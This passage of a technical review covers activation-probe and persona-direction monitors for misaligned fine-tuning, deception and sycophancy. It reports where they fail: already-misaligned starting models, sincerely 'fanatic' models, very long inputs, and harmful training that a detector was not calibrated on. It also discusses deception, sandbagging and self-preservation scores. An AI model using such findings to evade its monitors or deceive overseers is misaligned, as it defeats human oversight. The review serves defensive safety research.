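The main axis in the seven-trait study may largely reflect this same movement away from the trained assistant, but confirming that would require comparing the two axes directly. It would fit with *The Assistant Axis*, where the main difference among 240 traits was how much each resembled the default assistant. Subtracting the main axis from a sycophancy monitor would make the monitor less sensitive to harmless training. It would also remove a partly useful warning, since distance along that axis ranks dangerous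 checkpoints above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.939.

### What the seven-score monitor adds

The best version of the monitor uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Nghiem and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on the 468 held-out checkpoints, 217 of which were dangerous.

| Input | Prediction method | Dangerous missed | Safe flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
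| Seven trait scores | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait scores | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Main axis only | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" direction only | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" direction only | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Size of the activation shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |

The "evil" direction comes from applying the standard persona recipe to up to 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses. None of the dangerous held-out data is about enjoying cruelty, but the direction still flagged 209 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, along with 64 of the 251 safe ones. As a monitor for malice, it would often be wrong, but it could still help decide which checkpoints need a proper behavioural test.

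The seven scores beat the evil direction only with the nonlinear methods. With linear prediction, the two have about the same AUROC, but the evil direction misses far fewer dangerous checkpoints. The size of the activation shift, which ignores direction, has a higher AUROC than the main axis, so distance from the starting point explains a good deal by itself.

The choice of traits still matters. Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven directions with directions for verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity. The random forest then missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and 43.9% with seven random directions.

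A monitor that uses only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility makes exactly as many errors as one that uses all seven traits. Using honesty alone, it misses only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, though this figure doesn't count false alarms. Using harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, it misses 29%, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint. Harmlessness and helpfulness contribute most to the main axis, so the traits that best describe the shared drift are not necessarily the best at detecting danger.

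Sycophancy was among the least useful traits in every model. Nghiem and colleagues sensibly advise against treating the seven scores as separate measures of seven behaviours.

### How well the monitor generalises

The held-out test is easier than one might expect from its 468 checkpoints. No model trained on the evil numbers dataset became dangerous, while all 24 runs on the other two datasets eventually crossed the threshold. Those two datasets contain harmful advice, as does the medical dataset used for calibration.

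Nghiem and colleagues therefore refitted the monitor without any harmful advice in the calibration data. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when that data included a dataset that promotes reckless sports. Without the sports dataset, it missed every dangerous checkpoint in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which is unsurprising because the remaining data contained only three dangerous checkpoints from Llama and none from the other two. The monitor evidently has to be calibrated on some dangerous models, but they don't have to involve the same subject as the ones it is meant to detect.

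For each reckless story in the sports dataset, GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious version in answer to the same prompt, which allowed a controlled comparison. Models trained on the reckless stories gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, while those trained on the safe versions did so less than 0.5% of the time. In Llama, the safe training produced 72% as much drift as the reckless training, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. In Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%.

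In this comparison, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones, so it responds to something beyond the amount of training. It was less reliable in Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints, all close to the threshold. GPT-4o wrote only the safe stories, so differences in style may also have helped the monitor.

The alarm usually goes off when the misbehaviour appears. In the 24 dangerous runs, it went off at the same checkpoint as the threshold crossing 16 times, earlier four times, and later four times. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous.

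Reusing the monitor under other conditions is risky:

- **Full fine-tuning.** It missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers updated all the weights.
- **A different model.** A version calibrated on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4 but none in Qwen2.5 14B.
- **A misaligned starting point.** It never went off when a model was already misaligned before training began.

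The last failure happens because the drift score measures change. A model that starts out bad can stay bad without drifting much, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### How much different datasets share

Whitening the trait scores shows that the overlap between trait directions doesn't explain all of the shared drift. Even after whitening, unrelated changes can look similar because they share the same high-variance directions, as in Pandey's shuffled-label test.

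Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by whitening the activations themselves. They built a direction from misaligned minus aligned responses for each of four training datasets, and these are the cosines between them:

| | Insecure code | Medical advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.27 | | |
| Financial advice | 0.03 | 0.12 | |
| Extreme sports | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

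All six cosines are positive and above the level for an unrelated contrast, but most are small. Directions for insecure code from separate training runs had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other, so run-to-run noise doesn't explain the low values. Drake and Eberstadt describe the result as a partly shared subspace, in which each dataset has a largely distinct direction and some pairs have a little more in common.

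The financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 afterwards. The seven-trait study whitened the trait scores but not the activations, so some of the agreement between datasets there could come from the same high-variance directions.

The unwhitened cosine still determines how an ordinary projection behaves. In the hypothetical monitor described earlier, a cosine of 0.57 would cause false alarms on about 61% of responses that show only the other trait. Two kinds of misalignment can therefore set off each other's monitors even when they share almost nothing specific.

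Experiments that remove directions from a running model also suggest that the shared part is limited. Drake and Eberstadt tested a model that gave about 21% misaligned responses after training on bad medical advice. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to about 10%, while removing a random direction had no such effect. Removing the direction from insecure code didn't eliminate the behaviour, although code and medical advice had the largest overlap in the table.

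This is in some tension with the convergence that Soligo and colleagues reported. The studies differ in models and methods, and a small common component is compatible with both results. But a monitor built from one kind of harmful training could miss another, especially if it whitens the activations first.

Suppressing the direction during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller model away from its misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned responses rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, while steering along random directions gave 15.5% to 19.4%. They think the training compensated for the steering by relying more heavily on the direction. A direction that works in a monitor may therefore not be safe to suppress during training.

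### Equal rates, different behaviours

So far, misalignment has been a single rate. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately after fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets each. The behaviours include deception, sycophancy, hallucination, discrimination and abusive content. They report each change as a share of the room for deterioration:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

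where *r* is the rate of behaviour *b*. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate.

The changes clearly share a common component. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the usual eight-question misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average change. A calculation from the average changes for each of the eight original models shows that a single component accounts for about 88% of the variance between them. But just over half of that variance comes from one model, Ministral-3-14B, which got worse on everything and also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests.

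The single rate leaves 40.5% of the variance in the behaviour profiles unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the median of the largest difference on any behaviour was 0.28, four times what resampling the test questions would produce. For individual behaviours, the rate explained the following shares of the variance:

| Behaviour | Variance explained by the single rate |
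|---|---|
| Anti-human sentiment | 79% |
| Hallucination | 77% |
| Abusive content | 76% |
| Sycophancy | 43% |
| Deception | 28% |

A general signal would therefore be a better guide to hallucination than to sycophancy or deception. Part of the hallucination result may reflect lost knowledge rather than a change in character. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, with rates between 46% and 70%, so its scaled changes can look large.

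The difference between behaviours affects how to interpret the seven-score monitor's 1.8% miss rate, because the monitor's labels come from a single misalignment rate. Models trained on one mathematics dataset in the benchmark had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, even though deception rose by 0.31 on the scaled measure. A monitor trained to predict the single rate would learn to treat such models as safe. Nghiem and colleagues checked their monitor against a separate set of 140 prompts covering all seven traits, and the two agreed on 96.4% of checkpoints. But that test averages the traits into one score, so it could also hide a change in just one of them.

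### A general factor across models

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) looked for a general factor in behaviour without fine-tuning. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty under social pressure, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each response from 1 to 5.

Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. The average correlation was 0.54, and the first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance, against 7.8% for the second. Strategic deception had a loading of 0.963 on the first component, so a model's score on it closely tracked its score on that component. Sandbagging, or hiding one's abilities, had a loading of only 0.232.

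Only self-preservation had a negative loading, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden suggest that it may be opposed to general alignment, but with 24 models, a value this small is hard to distinguish from zero. The sign is also puzzling, because a high score on their scale means good behaviour. A negative loading would therefore mean that models with better general scores handled self-preservation slightly worse.

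This factor describes differences between models, whereas an activation direction exists inside one model. A simple version of the factor model is

$$x_{mk} = \lambda_k\, g_m + \varepsilon_{mk}$$

where *x* is the score of model *m* on behaviour *k*, *g* is the model's general score, λ is the behaviour's loading, and ε is everything else. Nothing in this equation refers to activations. Suppose that some developers spend heavily on safety training and others spend little. The first group's models could be more honest and more resistant to manipulation, and the two scores would be strongly correlated across models. Yet each model could represent honesty and manipulation along orthogonal directions, having learned them from separate training data.

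Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across objectives could explain their result. Capability could also explain it, since the general score correlated at 0.72 with a capability index in the 19 models with both measures. The judge may contribute too. Its overall scores agreed well with human ratings, but it often picked different failures to justify them, so a general preference for certain styles of answer could raise many scores together.

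A shared direction can also exist without a general factor across models. If 24 models all had the same direction and were equally well behaved overall, *g* would not vary among them, so the direction would produce no general factor.

Evidence for a common direction would have to come from within a model. A researcher could delete one direction from the model's activations and rescore all 37 behaviours. If most of them changed together, and deleting random directions of the same size had little effect, the behaviours would plausibly depend on a shared component. Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar ablation but measured only one overall rate of misalignment.

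## One general detector or several specific ones

An operator who monitors individual responses can use one detector for many kinds of misbehaviour or a separate detector for each. Research from 2026 supports both choices, partly because the studies used different criteria to evaluate detectors.

### A unified axis for deception and sycophancy

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (May 2026) is the most direct attempt at a general persona detector. The researchers had two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, play characters. For deception, there were eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. For sycophancy, there were five characters who please the user, such as a yes-man, and five blunt ones, such as a critic. Each character answered 10 or 12 questions under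 two versions of its instructions, and the average activation over those answers became the character's vector.

For the unified axis, they pooled all 13 harmful and 12 harmless characters, with ten questions from each set. They subtracted the average vector, ran a principal component analysis and kept the first three components, *u₁* to *u₃*. Any new response with activation *a* then becomes three numbers:

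$$z = (a\cdot u_1,\; a\cdot u_2,\; a\cdot u_3)$$

They trained a logistic regression on these three numbers using one dataset, tested it on the others, and compared it with a regression on the full activation. They used ten datasets, five for each behaviour.

The full activation contains thousands of numbers, and the smallest training set has only 84 examples, so a regression can fit almost any quirk of the dataset. A regression on only three numbers is much less able to do this. Any reduction this drastic would have the same benefit, whether or not it involved personas, so the researchers included two controls, one that projects onto random directions and one that uses the leading components of the dataset's own activations.

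The persona components improved transfer for most pairs of datasets, and the unified axis helped most where the full activation had transferred badly. But the paper's text gives no average gain over either control, so it is uncertain how much the personas themselves contributed. The random control for the separate deception and sycophancy axes had only one dimension, so it is a weak comparison for a probe that uses three.

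On some tests within a single dataset, the persona components did worse than the full activation. This makes sense because the components discard quirks of the dataset, which are useful as long as the data stays the same. An operator with plenty of labelled examples from their own traffic might therefore prefer the full activation.

The test sets contain between 22 and 201 responses, and none of the five for sycophancy has more than 40. A measured AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.2 with 11 positive and 11 negative cases, and still ±0.07 with 201 cases. A consistent pattern over many pairs of datasets is therefore stronger evidence than any single result here. The larger model adds only limited support because, according to the appendix, its axis was built using the smaller model's answers.

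A more basic limitation is that the study never puts deceptive and sycophantic responses in the same test, so its benchmark rewards a detector that responds to both. A probe trained on deception does well on a sycophancy dataset if it ranks sycophantic responses above the others. In a cross-trait matrix, the same result would count against a deception monitor, unless the sycophantic responses were also deceptive. If both behaviours raised a score by 4, with noise of standard deviation 1, the score would have an AUROC of 0.998 on each dataset but only 0.5 at distinguishing deceptive responses from sycophantic ones.

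"Harmful" is also too broad a name for the unified axis. All 13 harmful characters hold back something the listener ought to hear, such as a damaging fact or an honest disagreement, while the 12 harmless ones are all candid, so the axis could be measuring candour. No character is openly malicious or defined by making up facts, so we don't know how the axis would respond to evil or hallucination.

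### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend the opposite, that an organisation decide which kind of deception it fears and build a probe for that. They trained probes in Gemma 2 9B for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery. Each probe contrasts two system prompts followed by the same factual statement. For evasion, one prompt tells the model to answer directly and the other to deflect or change the subject. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so the probe could not learn whether the statement was true.

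The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance across 2,000 probes, far more than any other factor tested. The layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%.

They then tested the probes on ten existing deception datasets:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Baseline, from general prompts about honesty | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen from the test results | 0.797 |

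The last figure is an upper limit, because the best of 16 noisy scores would look good even if the probes were equally useful. Luck doesn't seem to explain all of it. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. But choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the deception in question.

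A fairer test is to decide in advance which probe matches which type. The researchers generated a dataset for each type, half deceptive and half honest, and ran every probe on every dataset. The matching probe ranked in the top three for its own type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. It beat the baseline in 12 of 16. The probes evidently contain some information about type, but in half of the cases at least three other probes outperformed the matching one.

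The best matching probes had AUROCs of 0.999 for evasion, 0.993 for hoaxes and 0.989 for forgery. Many of the other probes also did well on the same three datasets, so these figures don't by themselves show specific detection. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a general intent to deceive.

The correlations between the probes' scores support this. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, so an operator who ran all six would rarely see one go off alone. Six others formed a looser group at 0.53, three more formed a group at 0.59, and the counterfeit probe belonged to no group.

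The 16 names therefore correspond to about four distinguishable signals, and the names are a poor guide to which probes behave alike. For example, the forgery prompt asks for fabricated details or evidence, and the counterfeit prompt asks for fake sources or evidence. The instructions are almost the same, but of the two, only the forgery probe behaves like the one for white lies.

This study doesn't test one type against another either, because each dataset compares a single type with honesty. Researchers could test whether the scores identify the type by putting all 16 scores for an evasive response on a common scale and checking whether evasion ranked first.

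### How broad one detector can be

More varied training data can make a general detector much better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. On one benchmark, their strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting AI agents working on hidden side tasks, slightly above the best language-model monitor that read only the agents' actions. That probe is a small neural network that takes activations from several layers and many tokens, so a single persona direction may not benefit as much from the same data.

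Hollinsworth and colleagues target something narrower than deception. They look for statements that the model believes are false, and deliberately leave out those that are true but misleading, such as a spin doctor's account that omits a damaging fact. Their probe uses activations taken after a follow-up question. On a second benchmark with longer episodes, a broad question about doing anything the user hadn't asked for led to false positives, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task.

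A general detector with less varied training can fail badly. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on a standard lie-detection dataset plus a supplementary one and tested them on four other kinds of lie. One logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.76 when the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself. When the model falsely denied knowing something hazardous, the AUROC was 0.14, so the probe usually ranked the lies as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained only on the hazardous-knowledge dataset, using activations after a follow-up question, reached 0.94. The model's activations therefore contained information that could identify these lies, but the general probe didn't use it correctly.

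### The price of running several

Several specific detectors together produce more false alarms than one does, and keeping the total down means raising every threshold. *AgentDecept* shows how much this can reduce detection. Besides its falsification probe, it tests a combined alarm that goes off if any of three probes, for falsification, concealment or equivocation, crosses its threshold.

| Neutral turns flagged | Cases caught by the falsification probe | Cases caught by the combined alarm |
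|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 7 of 39 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 14 of 39 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 29 of 39 |

Because 37 of the 39 cases were falsification, the combined alarm had only two extra cases to find, and the experiment can't show whether the concealment probe detects concealment. At a 5% false alarm rate, the combined alarm missed at least eight falsifications that the single probe caught, presumably because false alarms from the other two probes used up part of the 5%.

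### A two-stage monitor

A compromise is to use a general score to decide whether to look at a response, and specific scores to guess what is wrong with it. The general score is the projection onto a general direction, such as the first component of the unified axis. Each specific score is a residual score, the projection onto what remains of a trait's direction after subtracting the general one. To keep the traits from setting off each other's alarms, the operator would also have to project out the other traits, which loses signal, as described earlier.

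If the general score and one residual score are both high, the operator has a reason to review the response and a trait to check first. For example, if the sycophancy residual is high, the reviewer would first check whether the user expressed a view and whether the response panders to it. Two high residuals may mean that the response shows both traits.

A high general score with no high residual is reason to review the response, but not to label it with a specific trait. The response may contain misbehaviour that none of the trait monitors covers, or it may be harmless, like an answer in the voice of a pirate. Human reviewers are best suited to decide which. *Hodoscope* (2026) takes this approach to monitoring AI agents, presenting unusual behaviour for human review without predefined categories. It measures success by how many actions a person has to examine before finding a real problem.

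When only a residual score is high, it is worth a second look if the trait is serious or is known to have little general component. A residual can pick up an irrelevant feature of style, but sycophancy could plausibly produce the same pattern, because the default assistant is itself agreeable.

A harmful response can score low on every detector, which leaves the operator no reason to act on it. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that its probes detected a lying model 96–100% of the time. Such probes measure whether a model believes it is being honest, so a model that sincerely believes in a harmful aim can go undetected. The operator could estimate how much the monitor misses by reviewing a random sample of low-scoring responses.

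The design is weakest when the operator checks the residual scores only after the general alarm goes off. The table uses the same invented monitor as before, with both thresholds set to 2.

| Cosine between trait and general direction | General alarm | Residual alarm | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 84% | 74% | 62% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 93% | 46% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 97% | 15% | 97% |
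| 0 | 2.3% | 98% | 2.2% | 98% |

At a cosine of 0.25, the residual monitor would catch nearly every case, but the operator would never review most of them. If the cosine is negative, as it may be for sycophancy, text that shows the trait is less likely to be reviewed than neutral text.

Loosening the first threshold helps somewhat. If the operator sends 10% of neutral responses to the second stage, the general score catches 76% of cases at a cosine of 0.5 and 39% at 0.25. At a cosine of 0 it catches 10%, no better than random selection. The only fix for such a trait is to let its residual score trigger a review by itself. Doing this for three traits would raise the false alarm rate on neutral text from 2.3% to about 9%, assuming the scores are independent.

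### Thresholds and the cost of a wrong label

The two stages need separate thresholds because they involve different mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that a response contains misbehaviour, and *p* the probability that a response under review shows the suggested trait. Then the operator should

$$\text{review if } q > \frac{R}{M}, \qquad \text{suggest the trait if } p > \frac{W}{B+W}$$

where *R* is the cost of a review, *M* the cost of missing a case, *B* the benefit of a correct label and *W* the cost of a wrong one. If a missed case costs as much as 100 reviews, a 1% chance of misbehaviour is enough to justify looking. If a correct label saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes 90, the operator should suggest a trait only when at least 90% sure of it. For a team that would rewrite its training data on the strength of the label, *W* is far larger.

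A trait label can also bias the person or model that reviews the response, so it seems sensible to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the label.

Estimating *p* requires labelled responses that have passed the first stage. The general and residual scores may be correlated in live text, so a residual threshold that gives 2% false alarms on all responses could give a much higher rate on those that reach review. The rate of sycophancy among those responses also probably differs from the rate in the full traffic, which changes the share of alarms that are correct, as in the earlier example with 10,000 responses.

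*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, with thresholds set by weighting errors differently. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question 2. A persona monitor could use similar weights for its general score. For the residual scores, I expect false alarms on other traits to deserve the most weight, since naming the wrong trait is the main harm at that stage.

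The thresholds need recalibration whenever the model or its traffic changes. The seven-score fine-tuning monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in one model it had not been calibrated on. Long inputs can also cause missed detections. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts and averaged its scores over all tokens, and it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. A persona score averaged over a long response could fail the same way.

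### Cascades in use

The first stage of this design already exists in other kinds of monitoring. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced what it describes as the first cascade from an activation probe to a language model. The probe detects one property, whether a conversation is high-stakes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. An alarm from the probe only triggers this second check, so the first stage's threshold can be loose without causing many refusals. The full system flagged 0.05% of production traffic and used less than a fortieth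 of the compute needed to run a large classifier on every exchange.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score, and consult a language model only in between:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases}\text{harmless} & s \le \tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & s \ge \tau_2\end{cases}$$

They got a lower error rate by consulting the language model on 8% of prompts than by using either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea within a single activation monitor, which computes more complex terms only when the linear score is uncertain. Anthropic's arrangement suits persona monitoring better because a very high general score may be enough to show that something is wrong, but a second stage is still needed to identify the trait.

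All of these cascades make a yes-or-no decision about one property. Tests of the second stage alone can have the same limitation. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for example, includes sycophancy among its misbehaviours but scores language-model monitors only on whether they classify a response as misbehaviour or benign. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a cascade identifies the right trait.

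Such a test would count how often the monitor names the right trait, a wrong trait or no trait for the responses that reach the second stage. It would also need a simple baseline, such as always naming the most common trait. If 1,000 of those responses show only hallucination and 100 show only sycophancy, that baseline is right 91% of the time. Reporting results separately for each trait would show that it is wrong about every sycophantic response.
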